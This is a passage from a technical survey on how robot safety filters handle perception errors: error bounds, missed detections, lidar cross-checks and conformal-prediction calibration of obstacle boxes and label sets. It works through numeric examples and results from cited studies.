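| Safe for every possible state | 0% | 4.68 s |
| Worst case of the command-free part | 0% | 4.58 s |
| Learned | 0% | 4.56 s |

The three safe filters took at most 0.18 seconds longer than the ordinary one, although the filter that had to be safe for every state also timed out in 2% of flights. Caution adds little time when there is only one obstacle in open space. The comparison leaves out the original condition of Dean and colleagues, which Rober and colleagues consider hard or impossible to satisfy when errors are large.

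They also tested the learned filter on a real four-legged robot that had to pass two obstacles. The robot underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and the team added a sideways error of 15 cm. The ordinary filter kept the robot clear of the obstacles in seven of ten trials, and the learned filter did so in all ten. With so few trials the difference could be chance, although the ordinary filter failed in the way you would expect from the position errors. The team had measured the drift beforehand and set the error bound to cover it, so the test doesn't show what happens when the drift is larger than expected.

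### What the bound costs in free space

Suppose a velocity-controlled robot with a radius of 0.25 m drives straight between two thin posts 0.9 m apart, with α(h) = 0.5h. Its centre has 0.4 m of room from side to side. An error bound of ε removes ε from each side, so the gap closes at ε = 0.2 m. The robot has to slow down even when ε is well below 0.2 m. The table gives the lowest speed limit along the way, first with a plain margin of ε and then with the full measurement-robust condition.

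| Error bound ε | Room for the robot's centre | Speed limit, margin only | Speed limit, full condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 m | 0.26 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0.30 m | 0.22 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.17 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| 0.15 m | 0.10 m | 0.11 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0 | closed | closed |

At ε = 0.1 m, the full condition halves the speed that the plain margin allows, because it also covers errors that change as the robot moves. A robot of radius r needs a gap of at least 2(r + ε). With the Segway's bound of ε = 0.4 m, this robot would need a 1.3 m gap, which is wider than most doorways.

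A single error bound has to cover the largest error anywhere, even if errors are smaller where space is tight. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that the errors of learned vision systems often depend on the state. Suppose a camera's distance error is at most 10% of the true distance and the robot must stay 0.5 m from an obstacle. A single bound covering distances up to 4 m would be 0.4 m, so the robot would stop at an estimated 0.9 m. If the bound shrinks with distance, the robot can approach to an estimated 0.55 m. Walia and colleagues use a state-dependent noise model in a state estimator and combine it with a tail-risk clearance like the one in *Splat-CBF*. In two simple simulations, their filter was safer and less cautious than one that assumed constant noise. The theorem of Dean and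 colleagues also allows ε to vary with the measurement, but someone still has to establish how large the error is at each distance.

### No estimate, no bound

All of these methods bound the difference between an estimate and the true value, so they cannot account for an object that is missing from the map and has no estimate. In the radar filter, for example, each detected object sets an upper limit on the robot's forward speed, and the filter applies the lowest limit. If the radar detects nothing, the filter passes the nominal command through unchanged. A larger ε lowers the limits from detected objects but does not add one for an undetected object.

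A larger ε also means the radar must detect objects earlier. Even with perfect measurements, the robot can retreat at 0.3 m/s, so it must detect an object closing at 1 m/s from at least 1.2 m away to keep its 0.5 m buffer. With the error margin, that distance grows to 1.46 m.

*ATOM-CBF* has the same limit, but its tests could not show it. In those tests, the network always reported the distance and direction of exactly one obstacle, so there was always an estimate for the margin to enlarge. An object detector can return an empty list, which leaves no estimate to enlarge.

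Mootz and colleagues state that their margin does not cover missed detections. Their robot remembers an object for up to eight radar frames, or 0.4 seconds, after last detecting it, which helps with short gaps in detection but not with objects the radar never detects. In simulation, lowering the chance of detection to 60% per frame raised the number of encounters in which the robot entered the buffer from 2 to 7 out of 508.

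## Objects the perception model misses

To account for an object that has no estimate, a filter needs information from outside the map. That can be a measured rate of misses, a probability distribution over how many objects there are, or a second detector that fails in different situations from the first.

### From a detection rate to a bound on risk

Ravichandran and colleagues derive the 10% risk bound for their system, CORE, from a measured rate. They start with a detection function m(r), a lower bound on the chance that one new observation reveals an unsafe region at distance r. The proof then takes five steps:

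1. Let r be the distance from the robot to the nearest unsafe region that is missing from the map. Nobody knows r, so the method works with averages over its possible values.
2. Define D = c/(r + ℓ), where c and ℓ are positive constants. D grows as the robot approaches the missing hazard and peaks at c/ℓ when the robot enters it. With the published values, c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1 m, D is 0.24 at 4 m, 1 at 0.9 m and 10 on entry.
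3. Driving can raise D. Looking and finding nothing lowers its average, because a nearby hazard would probably have shown up. The robot must look often enough to keep the average at or below c(δ − γ)/ℓ, which is 1 for δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.
4. Apply Ville's inequality. If a non-negative quantity starts at 1 and its expected next value is never above its current one (a nonnegative supermartingale), the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10. A gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair games has at most this chance of ever holding ten. The robot therefore enters a missing hazard with probability at most δ − γ.
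5. Add γ, the share of scenes in which m(r) is wrong because the model can't detect the hazard. The total is δ.

The third step depends on m falling with distance. If the model misses near and far hazards equally often, an empty image provides no information about where a missed hazard might be, and the average of D stays the same. The team's m barely changes with distance, so extra observations would improve this version little. The certificate instead comes from a second calculation, which counts how many observations the robot makes on its way to a hazard.

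The fourth step needs more than a cap on D's average. Suppose D has an independent 10% chance of being 10 in each minute and is otherwise 0. Its average is always 1, but it has a 96% chance of reaching 10 at least once in 30 minutes. Ravichandran and colleagues state that the controllers in their calculation meet the stricter requirement. But the calculation covers only one approach to one hazard, so it is safest to read their 10% figure as the risk for each missing hazard the robot heads for, even though the theorem refers to whole trajectories.

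### What the certificate assumes

The certificate has δ = 0.1 and a safe starting radius of 4 m, so no missed hazard is closer than that at the start. In the worst case, the robot drives straight at a missed hazard at its top speed of 0.35 m/s and reaches it after 11.4 s. With about 3 s per observation, it observes the hazard's location three times, from 4 m, 2.7 m and 1.3 m away.

The vision-language model got 85% of unsafe rules right on 100 test images. The team lowers this to a detection rate of 75% to allow for the small sample, so the chance of missing the hazard in all three looks is 0.25³, or 1.6%. The criterion also penalises late detection, but three looks satisfy it easily. By the same formula, two looks would be the minimum.

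The real robot may not get two usable looks at a hazard. Ravichandran and colleagues measured an average of 4.37 s for reasoning about an image and 0.75 s for locating the hazards in it. At 5.1 s per observation, only two looks fit into the approach. The system also discards measurements within 3 m, so only the look at 4 m could add the hazard to the map, and a single look with a 75% detection rate misses a quarter of hazards. The bound is more plausible if the nearest missing hazard starts 7 m away, at the far end of the range the system uses. The robot can then travel 4 m before the system starts discarding measurements, which is enough for two or three looks.

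The 85% figure also measures only whether the model states the right rule. The system still has to find the hazard's pixels and work out where they lie on the floor, and on the real robot these steps caused most of the failures.

As described earlier, the body of the paper reserves a third of the 10% for scenes in which detection always fails. The calculation in the appendix sets this share, γ, to zero, an assumption that Ravichandran and colleagues call "not conservative". Their cautious alternative assumes that the model always fails in 25% of scenes and works perfectly in the rest, so δ = γ = 0.25 and the guarantee covers only 75% of trajectories. The two figures differ only because of what they assume about repeated looks.

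### Looking again

If a model detects 85% of hazards per look, it misses 0.15², or 2.25%, of them on both of two independent looks. Suppose the model can never detect 5% of hazards. For the average to stay at 85%, it must detect the others 89.5% of the time. The table shows the share of hazards it misses on every look.

| Looks | Every hazard equally detectable | 5% never detectable | 15% never detectable |
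|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 2.25% | 6.05% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 5.11% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 5.00% | 15% |

More looks cannot bring the miss rate below the share of hazards the model never detects. Testing on unrelated images can't distinguish the three columns, because all of them start at 15%. Separating them requires several looks at each of many different hazards. To be 95% confident that the model always fails in fewer than 3.3% of scenes, the share reserved in the body of the paper, a team needs about 90 different scenes without one such failure. CORE's six unsafe simulated tasks are far too few to show this.

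There is evidence for both kinds of miss. In the simulated hospital, the model overlooked the wet-floor sign in one run but gave the right rule in the other four, so it could detect the sign. The classes that Yan's segmentation model lost after training are the other kind, because processing another frame doesn't recover them.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) assume that every missed car leads to a crash, rather than relying on later frames to detect it. In their example, a car approaches a stopped car, and the moving car's tracking software forgets an object after nine missed frames in a row. Five more missed frames lead to a crash. They put the detector's miss rate at about 23% per frame in suitable conditions. If misses were independent, fourteen in a row would happen about once in a billion attempts. Their assumption is surely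 too pessimistic, but a detector that misses a car because of glare or an odd paint job will probably miss it in the next frame as well.

### A belief about how many objects there are

Most filters treat an object as either in the map or not. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of objects as uncertain. It models the objects as a random finite set, which is a set whose size and members are both random. A full probability distribution over such sets takes a lot of computation to maintain, so the paper uses an approximation called a probability hypothesis density filter, which stores a density over space whose total in any region is the expected number of objects there.

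A particle filter represents this density with thousands of equally weighted particles, each a possible object with a position and a velocity. If the expected number of objects is four and the filter uses 3,000 particles, each particle has a weight of 1/750.

The failure region contains all positions at which an object would be too close to the robot. Let Λ be the total weight of the particles in it, which is the expected number of objects there. If the objects follow a Poisson process, the region is empty with probability exp(−Λ). CATNIPS uses the same formula for particles in a neural radiance field. The safety requirement is

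exp(−Λ) ≥ 1 − τ

where τ is the accepted risk. For τ = 0.05, the failure region may contain at most ln(1/0.95) = 0.051 expected objects. With particles that weigh 1/750 each, that allows 38 of them.

Han and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their Poisson belief and the true distribution and leave it to future work. The chance that a region contains at least one object never exceeds Λ, the expected number of objects in it. If Λ is correct, Λ ≤ 0.051 therefore keeps the risk at or below 5.1% even if the distribution isn't Poisson.

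The number of particles in the failure region changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. To get a barrier function, the software computes the clearance to each particle, ignores the 38 smallest values and takes a smooth minimum of the rest. If the result is non-negative, at most 38 particles are in the failure region. The smooth minimum underestimates the clearance, by at most 9 cm with the settings used in the obstacle tests. Han and colleagues prove that the safe set is forward invariant between sensor readings, when each particle moves at its estimated velocity. A new reading can suddenly leave the robot outside the set, and a later section covers the condition that prevents this.

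### Simulations and a water tank

In one simulation, a robot had to keep four moving objects inside a 50° field of view, using a sensor whose distance readings had a standard error of 1 m. At a risk level of 1%, it lost an object in 0 of 100 runs, and at 20%, it lost an object in 5. Two other filters, which used the same particles but reduced each cluster to a single position, lost an object in 49 and 31 runs.

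In another simulation, the robot had to avoid obstacles of unknown shape. The comparison filter kept the robot away from the points in the current depth scan. The table gives the share of 100 runs that ended in a collision.

| Scene | Belief barrier, 5% risk | Belief barrier, 15% risk | Distance to current points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obstacles and moving cylinders | 1% | 1% | 19% |
| Cylinders approaching head-on | 0% | 0% | 24% |
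| L-shaped obstacle approaching head-on | 0% | 1% | 64% |

The comparison filter ignores how the points move, so the table mainly shows the value of predicting motion. The table gives little evidence about missed objects, because the simulated sensor covered all directions ten times a second. Han and colleagues also ran the field-of-view task with many false alarms, and the robot still kept every object in view. None of their tests varied how often the sensor missed objects.

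The hardware tests used a 3D sonar mounted on a BlueROV2, a small underwater robot, in a test tank. An operator steered the BlueROV2 towards wooden laths and another moving robot at about 0.2 m/s, and the filter kept it at a safe distance. In a head-on encounter, the BlueROV2 moved away in time, but it got too close when it used the comparison filter. These were individual demonstration runs, and a motion-capture system supplied the robot's position.

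### What the belief remembers

If the sensor misses an object only sometimes, the belief can retain the object between detections. In the standard form of this filter, when the sensor detects nothing at a particle's position, the update multiplies the particle's weight by 1 − p, where p is the assumed detection probability. Suppose an object is certainly in the failure region and p is 0.9. One empty reading lowers Λ from 1 to 0.1, which still blocks the robot. A second lowers it to 0.01, and the robot may proceed. The sonar takes five readings a second, so two empty readings take 0.4 s. If the sonar misses the object for longer, for instance because of the angle of its surface, the robot can drive into it.

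Han and colleagues' filter creates new particles from measurements, so an object that the sensor has never registered gets none. Λ is then zero where the object stands, so exp(−Λ) is 1 and the computed risk is zero.

One could instead give every region a small starting weight for objects nobody has seen. With one such object per 20 m² and a failure region of 1 m radius, Λ starts at 0.157 and the robot is not allowed to enter. One empty reading with detection probability p = 0.85 lowers Λ to 0.024, and the robot is then allowed to enter. Han and colleagues don't do this. This approach would combine their belief with a detection rate like CORE's, but the result would still depend on whether repeated looks are independent.

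### A detector that needs no labels

Another way to find missed objects is to check the perception model while the robot runs. Salvi and colleagues trained monitors that use information such as weather, time of day and image quality to predict when the model is failing. A monitor that raised alarms at random caught a miss in 20% of images. None of the four learned monitors caught more, although they raised fewer false alarms.

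Alternatively, the check can use a different sensor and an algorithm simple enough to analyse. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses Depth Clustering, an older method that finds obstacles in lidar scans by geometry alone. A lidar sends out laser beams stacked one above the other. In each direction, the algorithm goes up through the beams and computes the slope of the line between neighbouring hits, which is 0° on flat ground and 90° on an upright surface. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next, the algorithm labels the upper hit as part of an obstacle.

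The algorithm always detects an upright obstacle that is tall enough for two neighbouring beams to hit it. The slope is 0° on the ground, some angle a between the last ground hit and the first obstacle hit, and 90° between the two obstacle hits. The two changes in slope, a and 90° − a, add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, far above the threshold. Beams 0.2° apart are 17 cm apart at a distance of 50 m, so two will hit any upright object 35 cm tall. For the roof lidar in Waymo's public driving data, the minimum height was below 0.5 m at every distance up to the 75 m range.

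Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, used this limit to build a safety layer for cars. The name refers to Simplex, an older design in which a simple, provable controller takes over from a complex one when necessary. Here the safety layer compares the lidar obstacles with the output of the learned detector, and brakes if the learned detector has missed something on a collision course. A car can stop in time below the speed

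v = √((aL)² + 2ad) − aL

where a is the braking deceleration, L the delay and d the distance available for stopping. In the simulated set-up, with obstacles at least 0.75 m tall, a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 s, the limit was 17.7 m/s, which corresponds to about 21 m of stopping distance. Below it, the car with the safety layer did as well as one that braked from the first instant. The delay matters, since L = 0.5 s would lower the limit to 14.4 m/s.

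The safety layer needs no labels because avoiding a collision requires only the total area that obstacles cover. In one of the fatal crashes that motivated the work, the car's software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them. A barrier filter can follow the same principle by using labels to add margin but never to remove an obstacle.

The team tested the detector on 16 real clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data, with 7,565 labelled instances of obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The team inspected them by hand and attributed 153 to labelled boxes that were too large or out of place and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, which left no real misses. This is good evidence for ordinary traffic in good weather. But Waymo's annotators drew the boxes on lidar data, so an object that the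 lidar can't detect probably has no box, and the test wouldn't count it as a miss.

### Fewer unnecessary stops

The 2022 safety layer stops the car for some obstacles that are not in its way. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the learned system send lane positions to the safety layer, which then brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane. The safety layer releases the throttle for obstacles in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. It also reports missed obstacles to the route planner so that the planner can go around them.

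They tested the lane information in a simulator by making the learned driver ignore a parked obstacle, with ten runs per setting:

| System | Collisions per run, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2022 safety layer | 0 | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 70% |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car completed no routes with either safety layer, because the test ended once the car braked to a stop. In a separate simulator with a planner that could use the warnings, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

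Using lane information weakens the separation between the two layers. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles holds if the lane detector is right, and they argue that a car with wrong lane information is in danger anyway. If lane and obstacle detection fail together, the new design is at least as risky as the 2022 version by their formulas. In their tests, both outputs came from one network with the same camera and lidar inputs, so low sun could plausibly degrade both at once.

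The proof also assumes that all obstacles are static, though it still holds for obstacles moving away. For an approaching obstacle, the required detection range depends on the obstacle's speed as well as the robot's, as in Derajić's similar condition for a navigating robot.

The proof also assumes that the sensors work. Transparent, highly reflective or highly absorbent surfaces can break this assumption, as can smoke, dust, rain and fog. *Perception Simplex* gives a rule of thumb that haze cuts lidar range tenfold and dense fog cuts it a hundredfold. The simulated lidar's range would then fall from 100 m to 10 m in haze and 1 m in dense fog, lowering the safe speed to about 12 m/s and 3.6 m/s. The car has to detect the fog to apply the lower limit. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the same detection limit to aircraft and requires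 every beam that meets a solid surface within a known range to return, a condition that a clean glass door breaks.

### Hazards without physical bulk

| Hazard | CORE | Belief over objects | Lidar check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box of an unfamiliar kind | Unsafe by default, because it isn't floor | Covered once the sensor registers it | Covered if it is tall and wide enough |
| Cable on the floor | Covered if the model recognises it | Covered once the sensor registers it | Usually below the height limit |
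| Clean glass door | Covered if the model recognises it and the depth is right | Missing if the sensor registers only what is behind it | Outside the assumptions |
| Wet floor | Covered if the model recognises the sign or the water | Missing | Missing |

Some unsafe regions, such as a wet floor, the area behind a line of cones, or the space above a laptop, contain no obstacle that a range sensor can detect. Only a system that interprets the scene can add these regions to the unsafe set, so if it misses one, a geometric check won't find it.

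A geometric check still reduces the number of missed hazards. Suppose a robot meets 100 hazards, 80 of them solid, and its learned model misses 15% of each kind. If the lidar detects every solid one, the number of missed hazards falls from 15 to 3. The remaining three are non-solid regions like the wet floor, and the guarantee for them can be no better than the model's detection rate over repeated looks.

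A second vision model could catch hazards the first misses, but two models trained on similar images may miss the same ones. If each misses 15% of hazards, the share missed by both could be anywhere from 0 to 15%, depending on how much their misses overlap. A team would have to run both models on the same recorded drives to count the hazards neither detects.

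## Calibrating boxes and labels with conformal prediction

The filters in the last two sections depend on numbers that someone has to supply, such as the largest position error or the rate at which a model misses hazards. Teams often record some errors and pick a value near the worst one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces this guess with a rule for computing a bound from the recorded errors. The bound holds for the next scene with a chosen probability, for any perception model and any error distribution. It requires the next scene to come from the same source as the recorded ones, which is a strong assumption for a robot that goes to new places.

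### The 90th smallest of 99 errors

Suppose a team drives a robot through 99 rooms in which the team has measured every obstacle. For each room, the team records how far the worst-mapped obstacle sticks out of its mapped box, which is the room's calibration score. The team accepts a 10% chance of failure, so it takes the 90th smallest score, say 0.30 m. In the next room, the robot enlarges every box by 0.30 m on each side.

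The enlarged boxes cover every obstacle in that room with a probability of at least 90%. To see why, add the new room's unknown score to the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new room from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With probability 90% its rank is 90 or lower. At most 89 old scores then lie below it, so it can't exceed the 90th smallest. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule. With K scores and an accepted failure probability δ, the threshold is the pth smallest score, where

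p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If p is larger than K, there is no finite threshold. A failure probability of 10% therefore needs at least 9 calibration scenes, 1% needs at least 99, and 0.1% needs at least 999.

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. This holds if a team picks all the rooms independently from the same source. It fails if the 99 calibration scores come from frames of one drive, because the next room is not another frame of that drive. It also fails if they come from 99 offices and the robot then works in a barn.

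Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over both scenes and calibration sets. If a fifth of the rooms are cluttered, a robot that is right in all the tidy rooms and half of the cluttered ones still reaches 90%. A team normally calibrates only once, and with 99 calibration scenes the true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A team that wants to be confident in its own calibration set can choose a higher rank.

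### Boxes around chairs

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, apply this to 3DETR, a neural network that predicts 3D boxes around objects in a point cloud. They built 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m square with one to five chairs, and fixed 2,000 robot configurations for both calibration and route planning. A room's score is the smallest margin that makes the predicted boxes cover all visible chairs from every configuration.

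Larger boxes change a moving robot's route and therefore its views, so errors recorded along the old route don't describe the new one. Taking the worst configuration avoids this problem because the score covers all the views, which makes it valid for any route among them. The worst-case score gave a margin of 0.75 m for an accepted failure rate of 15%, while the comparison method, which averaged over positions as well as rooms, gave 0.05 m. Most views of a chair are apparently fine, but many rooms contain at least one bad view.

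They also wanted to be 99% confident that the coverage guarantee held for their one calibration set. By the standard formula, this means using about the 357th smallest of the 400 scores instead of the 341st.

A margin of 0.75 m around each box closes any gap narrower than 1.5 m, even to a robot with no width. The robot recovers some of this space by treating a place as occupied only if every view so far has marked it as occupied. The enlarged boxes from a front view and a side view may overlap in a much smaller region. Using only the overlap is valid because the guarantee covers all the views of a room together. When it holds, each view's boxes contain the chairs, and so does their overlap. If each view had a separate 85% guarantee, every new view would add to the risk that the overlap misses part of a chair.

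Using the calibrated boxes, the robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms. With the averaged margin, it collided in 14% of rooms, and the map showed part of a chair as free space in 54%. Changing one weight in the route planner lowered collisions to 2% but raised these map errors to 64%, so the averaged calibration is a poor guide to how a robot will perform with a different planner.

The team then tested a four-legged robot in 30 real layouts. With a margin of 0.73 m, it stayed safe in 90% of them, while with the averaged margin it hit a chair in half of them. The 90% is above the guaranteed 85%, but the guarantee did not strictly apply, because the calibration rooms were simulated and held at most five chairs, while the real ones held four to eight, including chairs not used in calibration. The result is better read as evidence that a large margin tolerates some mismatch between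 calibration and real rooms.

Missed objects count in this score, unlike in the error bounds for position estimates. If the network misses a visible chair that reaches 2 m beyond the nearest predicted box, the room's score is at least 2 m, because the other boxes have to grow until they cover it. If the network returns no boxes, no margin is enough and the score is infinite. The guarantee still holds with a finite margin if such rooms are rare, but the margin becomes infinite once there are more of them than the chosen rank leaves out. The score doesn't count chairs the robot cannot see, so the planner has to treat hidden space as unknown and stay out of it.

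A better detector needs a smaller margin, but further training leaves less data for calibration. With 200 rooms for further training and 200 for calibration, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached the goal in 94% of rooms. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 m and success fell to 76%.

### Margins that depend on the view

*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single margin with one that a small network chooses for each point on a route, then calibrates a correction to it. In simulated buildings with missed laser returns on glass, hidden obstacles and position drift, routes succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a single margin. They were 4.5% longer than routes without a margin, while single-margin routes were 12.2%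 longer. However, the network's most important input is the width of the passage, which comes from the robot's own map. A glass door missing from the map makes a passage look wide, and the network tends to choose small margins in wide passages.

*KEPT* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a signal that depends less on the map's accuracy. In a smoky tunnel, it compares the share of laser beams that return in each 30° wedge with the share the map predicts, and sorts the views into four classes of severity. Each class has its own margin, calibrated for 90% coverage. The forbidden region (the "keepout") is therefore wide where smoke hides the walls and narrow where the air is clear.

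The drawback is weaker coverage, because their score is for one grid cell instead of a whole environment. The guarantee is that an unsafe cell lies in the keepout with 90% probability. If 1,000 cells of a wall are unsafe, 100 of them may be outside the keepout on average, and this can happen in every tunnel. The cell the robot occupies is also not typical, because planners tend to route robots through missed obstacles. Kim and Kim point out that coverage at the robot's cell doesn't follow from their calibration, and they state it as a separate assumption.

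### Sets of possible labels

Conformal prediction can also return a set of labels. The calibration threshold then determines how unlikely a label must be before the robot may ignore it.

Sundarsingh and colleagues keep a probability for every class in every map cell, but those probabilities are unreliable. To calibrate them, they simulate 50 outdoor environments with known labels and drive ten random paths through each. An environment's score is 1 minus the lowest probability that the map gave to the true label in any observed cell, at any moment, on any path. If the map once gave "person" a probability of 0.04 in a cell that a person occupied, the score is at least 0.96.

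With a threshold of 0.96, the label set of a cell contains every class with a probability of at least 0.04. Suppose a cell has 0.90 for tree, 0.07 for person and 0.03 for free space. Its label set is {tree, person}, so the planner uses the 4 m clearance for a person instead of the 0.5 m clearance for a tree, the most probable label. Because the score covers the worst cell, moment and path, a single guarantee applies to the whole drive.

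Large sets can block every route. The planner then explores, driving to places where it can look again at cells with several possible labels. The table shows the results in 61 new environments. The uncalibrated sets include labels in order of decreasing probability until the map's own probabilities sum to the target.

| Planner | Target | All labels covered | Missions completed | Mean path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
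| Calibrated sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Most probable label | – | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

The calibrated sets come close to their targets, while the uncalibrated ones fall far short, so the map's probabilities are badly overconfident. The robot completed missions more often than its map was fully correct, because most wrong cells don't affect the route. But at the 90% target, it drove 47% farther than it did with the most probable labels, and exploration made up about a fifth of the distance it drove.

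The proof requires the worst case over all possible paths, and ten paths only approximate it. In a test with 1, 5, 10 and 20 paths, coverage stayed between 88% and 90%, so the approximation had little effect on coverage there. Coverage fell further, to 80.3% at the 90% target, when the number and placement of the trees varied and the light changed to dusk or dawn. The trees caused most of the drop. Missions still succeeded 93.4% of the time.

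The team also drove a real robot at targets of 90, 95 and 99%, and the path grew from 24.4 m to 25.8 m. These runs used the 50 simulated environments for calibration. Fifty scores are too few for a 99% target, so formally every cell should have had every label in its set at that target.

### A cell without a return

Sundarsingh and colleagues' guarantee covers only cells where the sensor has returned at least one measurement. They assume that the sensor looks in all directions, its range exceeds the largest clearance, and every occupied cell in range returns a measurement. A cell in range without a return therefore counts as free space. If the beams pass through a glass door or miss a thin pole, the cell gets no label set, and the planner may route the robot through it. This failure doesn't count against the 90% guarantee, because the calibration score also skips cells without a measurement.

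The label guarantee is therefore narrower than the one for chairs, where the score rises when the detector misses a visible object. A complete bound would need a separate term for sensor misses, such as the detection rates in the last section. The test robot also violated the first assumption because its camera covered only 90° ahead, but Sundarsingh and colleagues saw no mission fail for that reason.

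### Adding a word

All of this assumes a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary robot may learn a new hazard while driving, and adding that class can invalidate the threshold calibrated on the old list.

This problem usually comes from the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum over all labels. Suppose the exponentiated score for "chair" is 6 and those of all the other labels add up to 4. "Chair" then has a probability of 0.6 and belongs in the set if the threshold is 0.5. Adding two words whose exponentiated scores add up to 5 lowers that probability to 6/15, or 0.4, so the true label drops out of the set, although the image is the same. When Wang and colleagues increased the vocabulary from one word to four, the coverage of a softmax threshold fell from 100% to zero.

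Their system, *CoSMO*, avoids this by using each cell's stored image embedding directly. The score is the distance between that embedding and the text embedding of the true label. A new word adds one distance and leaves the others unchanged. A cell's label set contains all known words within a threshold distance of its embedding, and the planner again uses the largest clearance for any label in the set.

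The vocabulary starts empty. A larger model, or a person, acts as an expert who labels the cells around the robot a little later and supplies a clearance for each new word. These delayed labels also adjust the threshold. For each step, the software takes the worst score within 0.6 m of the robot and checks whether it exceeds the current threshold. It then updates a working error level a:

a ← a + 0.05 × (0.1 − e)

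where e is 1 if the check found a miss and 0 otherwise. The new threshold is the (1 − a) quantile of past scores. A miss lowers a by 0.045, which enlarges the sets, and a success raises it by 0.005. The two balance at one miss for every nine successes, which is the 90% target.

### Fewer collisions and fewer arrivals

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 2,195 simulated tasks in scanned buildings. The robot had to find one or more objects, and a task ended in a "semantic collision" as soon as the robot came closer to an object than the minimum distance set for that object's class.

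| Method | Semantic collisions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Most similar label | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| Largest clearance around everything | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Calibrated sets, perfect expert | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Calibrated sets, object detector as expert | 10.5% | 16.5% |

The collision rate falls from 25.5% to 9.8%, and using the most similar label without calibration achieves about four fifths of that drop. Calibration then removes a quarter of the remaining collisions but also a quarter of the completed tasks, so the robot completes 1.4 tasks per collision with or without it. With the largest clearance everywhere, the robot collides slightly less but completes far fewer tasks, because the clearance blocks doorways. In a spacious building, calibration cut collisions from 12.5% to 7.5% with almost no drop in completed tasks. In a cramped one, it cut collisions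 only from 26% to 23%, and completed tasks fell from 24.5% to 20%.

The hazards were five kinds of furniture and fittings with clearances of 0.2 to 0.5 m, such as 0.5 m for tables. The other 16 classes had no clearance. The results therefore provide little evidence about rare dangerous objects.

A smaller experiment gives reason to doubt that the coverage level matters much here. On 330 tasks, Wang and colleagues varied the target from 20% to 80%. Collisions occurred in 9.1% of tasks at the lowest target and 8.2% at the highest, a difference of three tasks. Using only the most similar label gave 12.4%, and the 80% target did no better than that (13.0%) when the expert was an object detector. If the coverage guarantee were what reduced collisions, the 20% target should have led to many more of them than the 80% target.

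### How far the 90% reaches

The update rule provably brings the share of misses to 10% in the long run, even if the scenes change in arbitrary ways. With the published step size and a starting level of 10%, the share after T steps is guaranteed to be within 19/T of that target. This margin is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 19 points after 100, so the bound is weak for short runs.

Misses can also come together, up to a limit. Each miss lowers a, and once a is below zero the threshold is infinite and every known word enters the set. But 180 successes in a row raise a from 0.1 to 1, and the robot can then miss 20 times in a row beside one person and still have an average miss rate of exactly 10%. This long-run average is a weaker guarantee than that of Sundarsingh and colleagues, under which at least 90% of whole drives have no miss at all, but it lets the threshold adapt to a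 new building.

The labels also describe where the robot was a moment ago. To bound the misses at the robot's current location, Wang and colleagues add two terms, one for the delay multiplied by how much the scores can change per step and one for the dependence between neighbouring steps. A team would have to estimate both terms. In simulation, delays of up to 100 steps barely affected collisions.

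On a real four-legged robot, the sets contained the true label 90.73% of the time, right at the intended rate. With this coverage, the robot found its target in 14 of 30 trials and came too close to an object in 5. There was no comparison run without calibration.

The guarantee also has gaps around unknown words. If no known word lies within the threshold, the label set is empty, and by default the robot adds no semantic clearance and only avoids bumping into the object. For example, if the vocabulary contains "table" and "cabinet" when the robot meets its first person, the person's cell may well get an empty set and no semantic clearance until the expert answers. Using the largest clearance for empty sets would close this gap in the proof. In tests, this change made no clear difference, and at most 6% of the collisions happened before the system had learned the class. However, the expert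 answered at every step in those tests, and there were only five hazard classes to learn.

A wrong set is harder to fix when it isn't empty. If the person's embedding lies close enough to "table", the set is {table} and the robot gives the person the same clearance as a table. The guarantee holds only if the true label is in the vocabulary and the robot has detected the obstacle.

### Scores that ignore the other words

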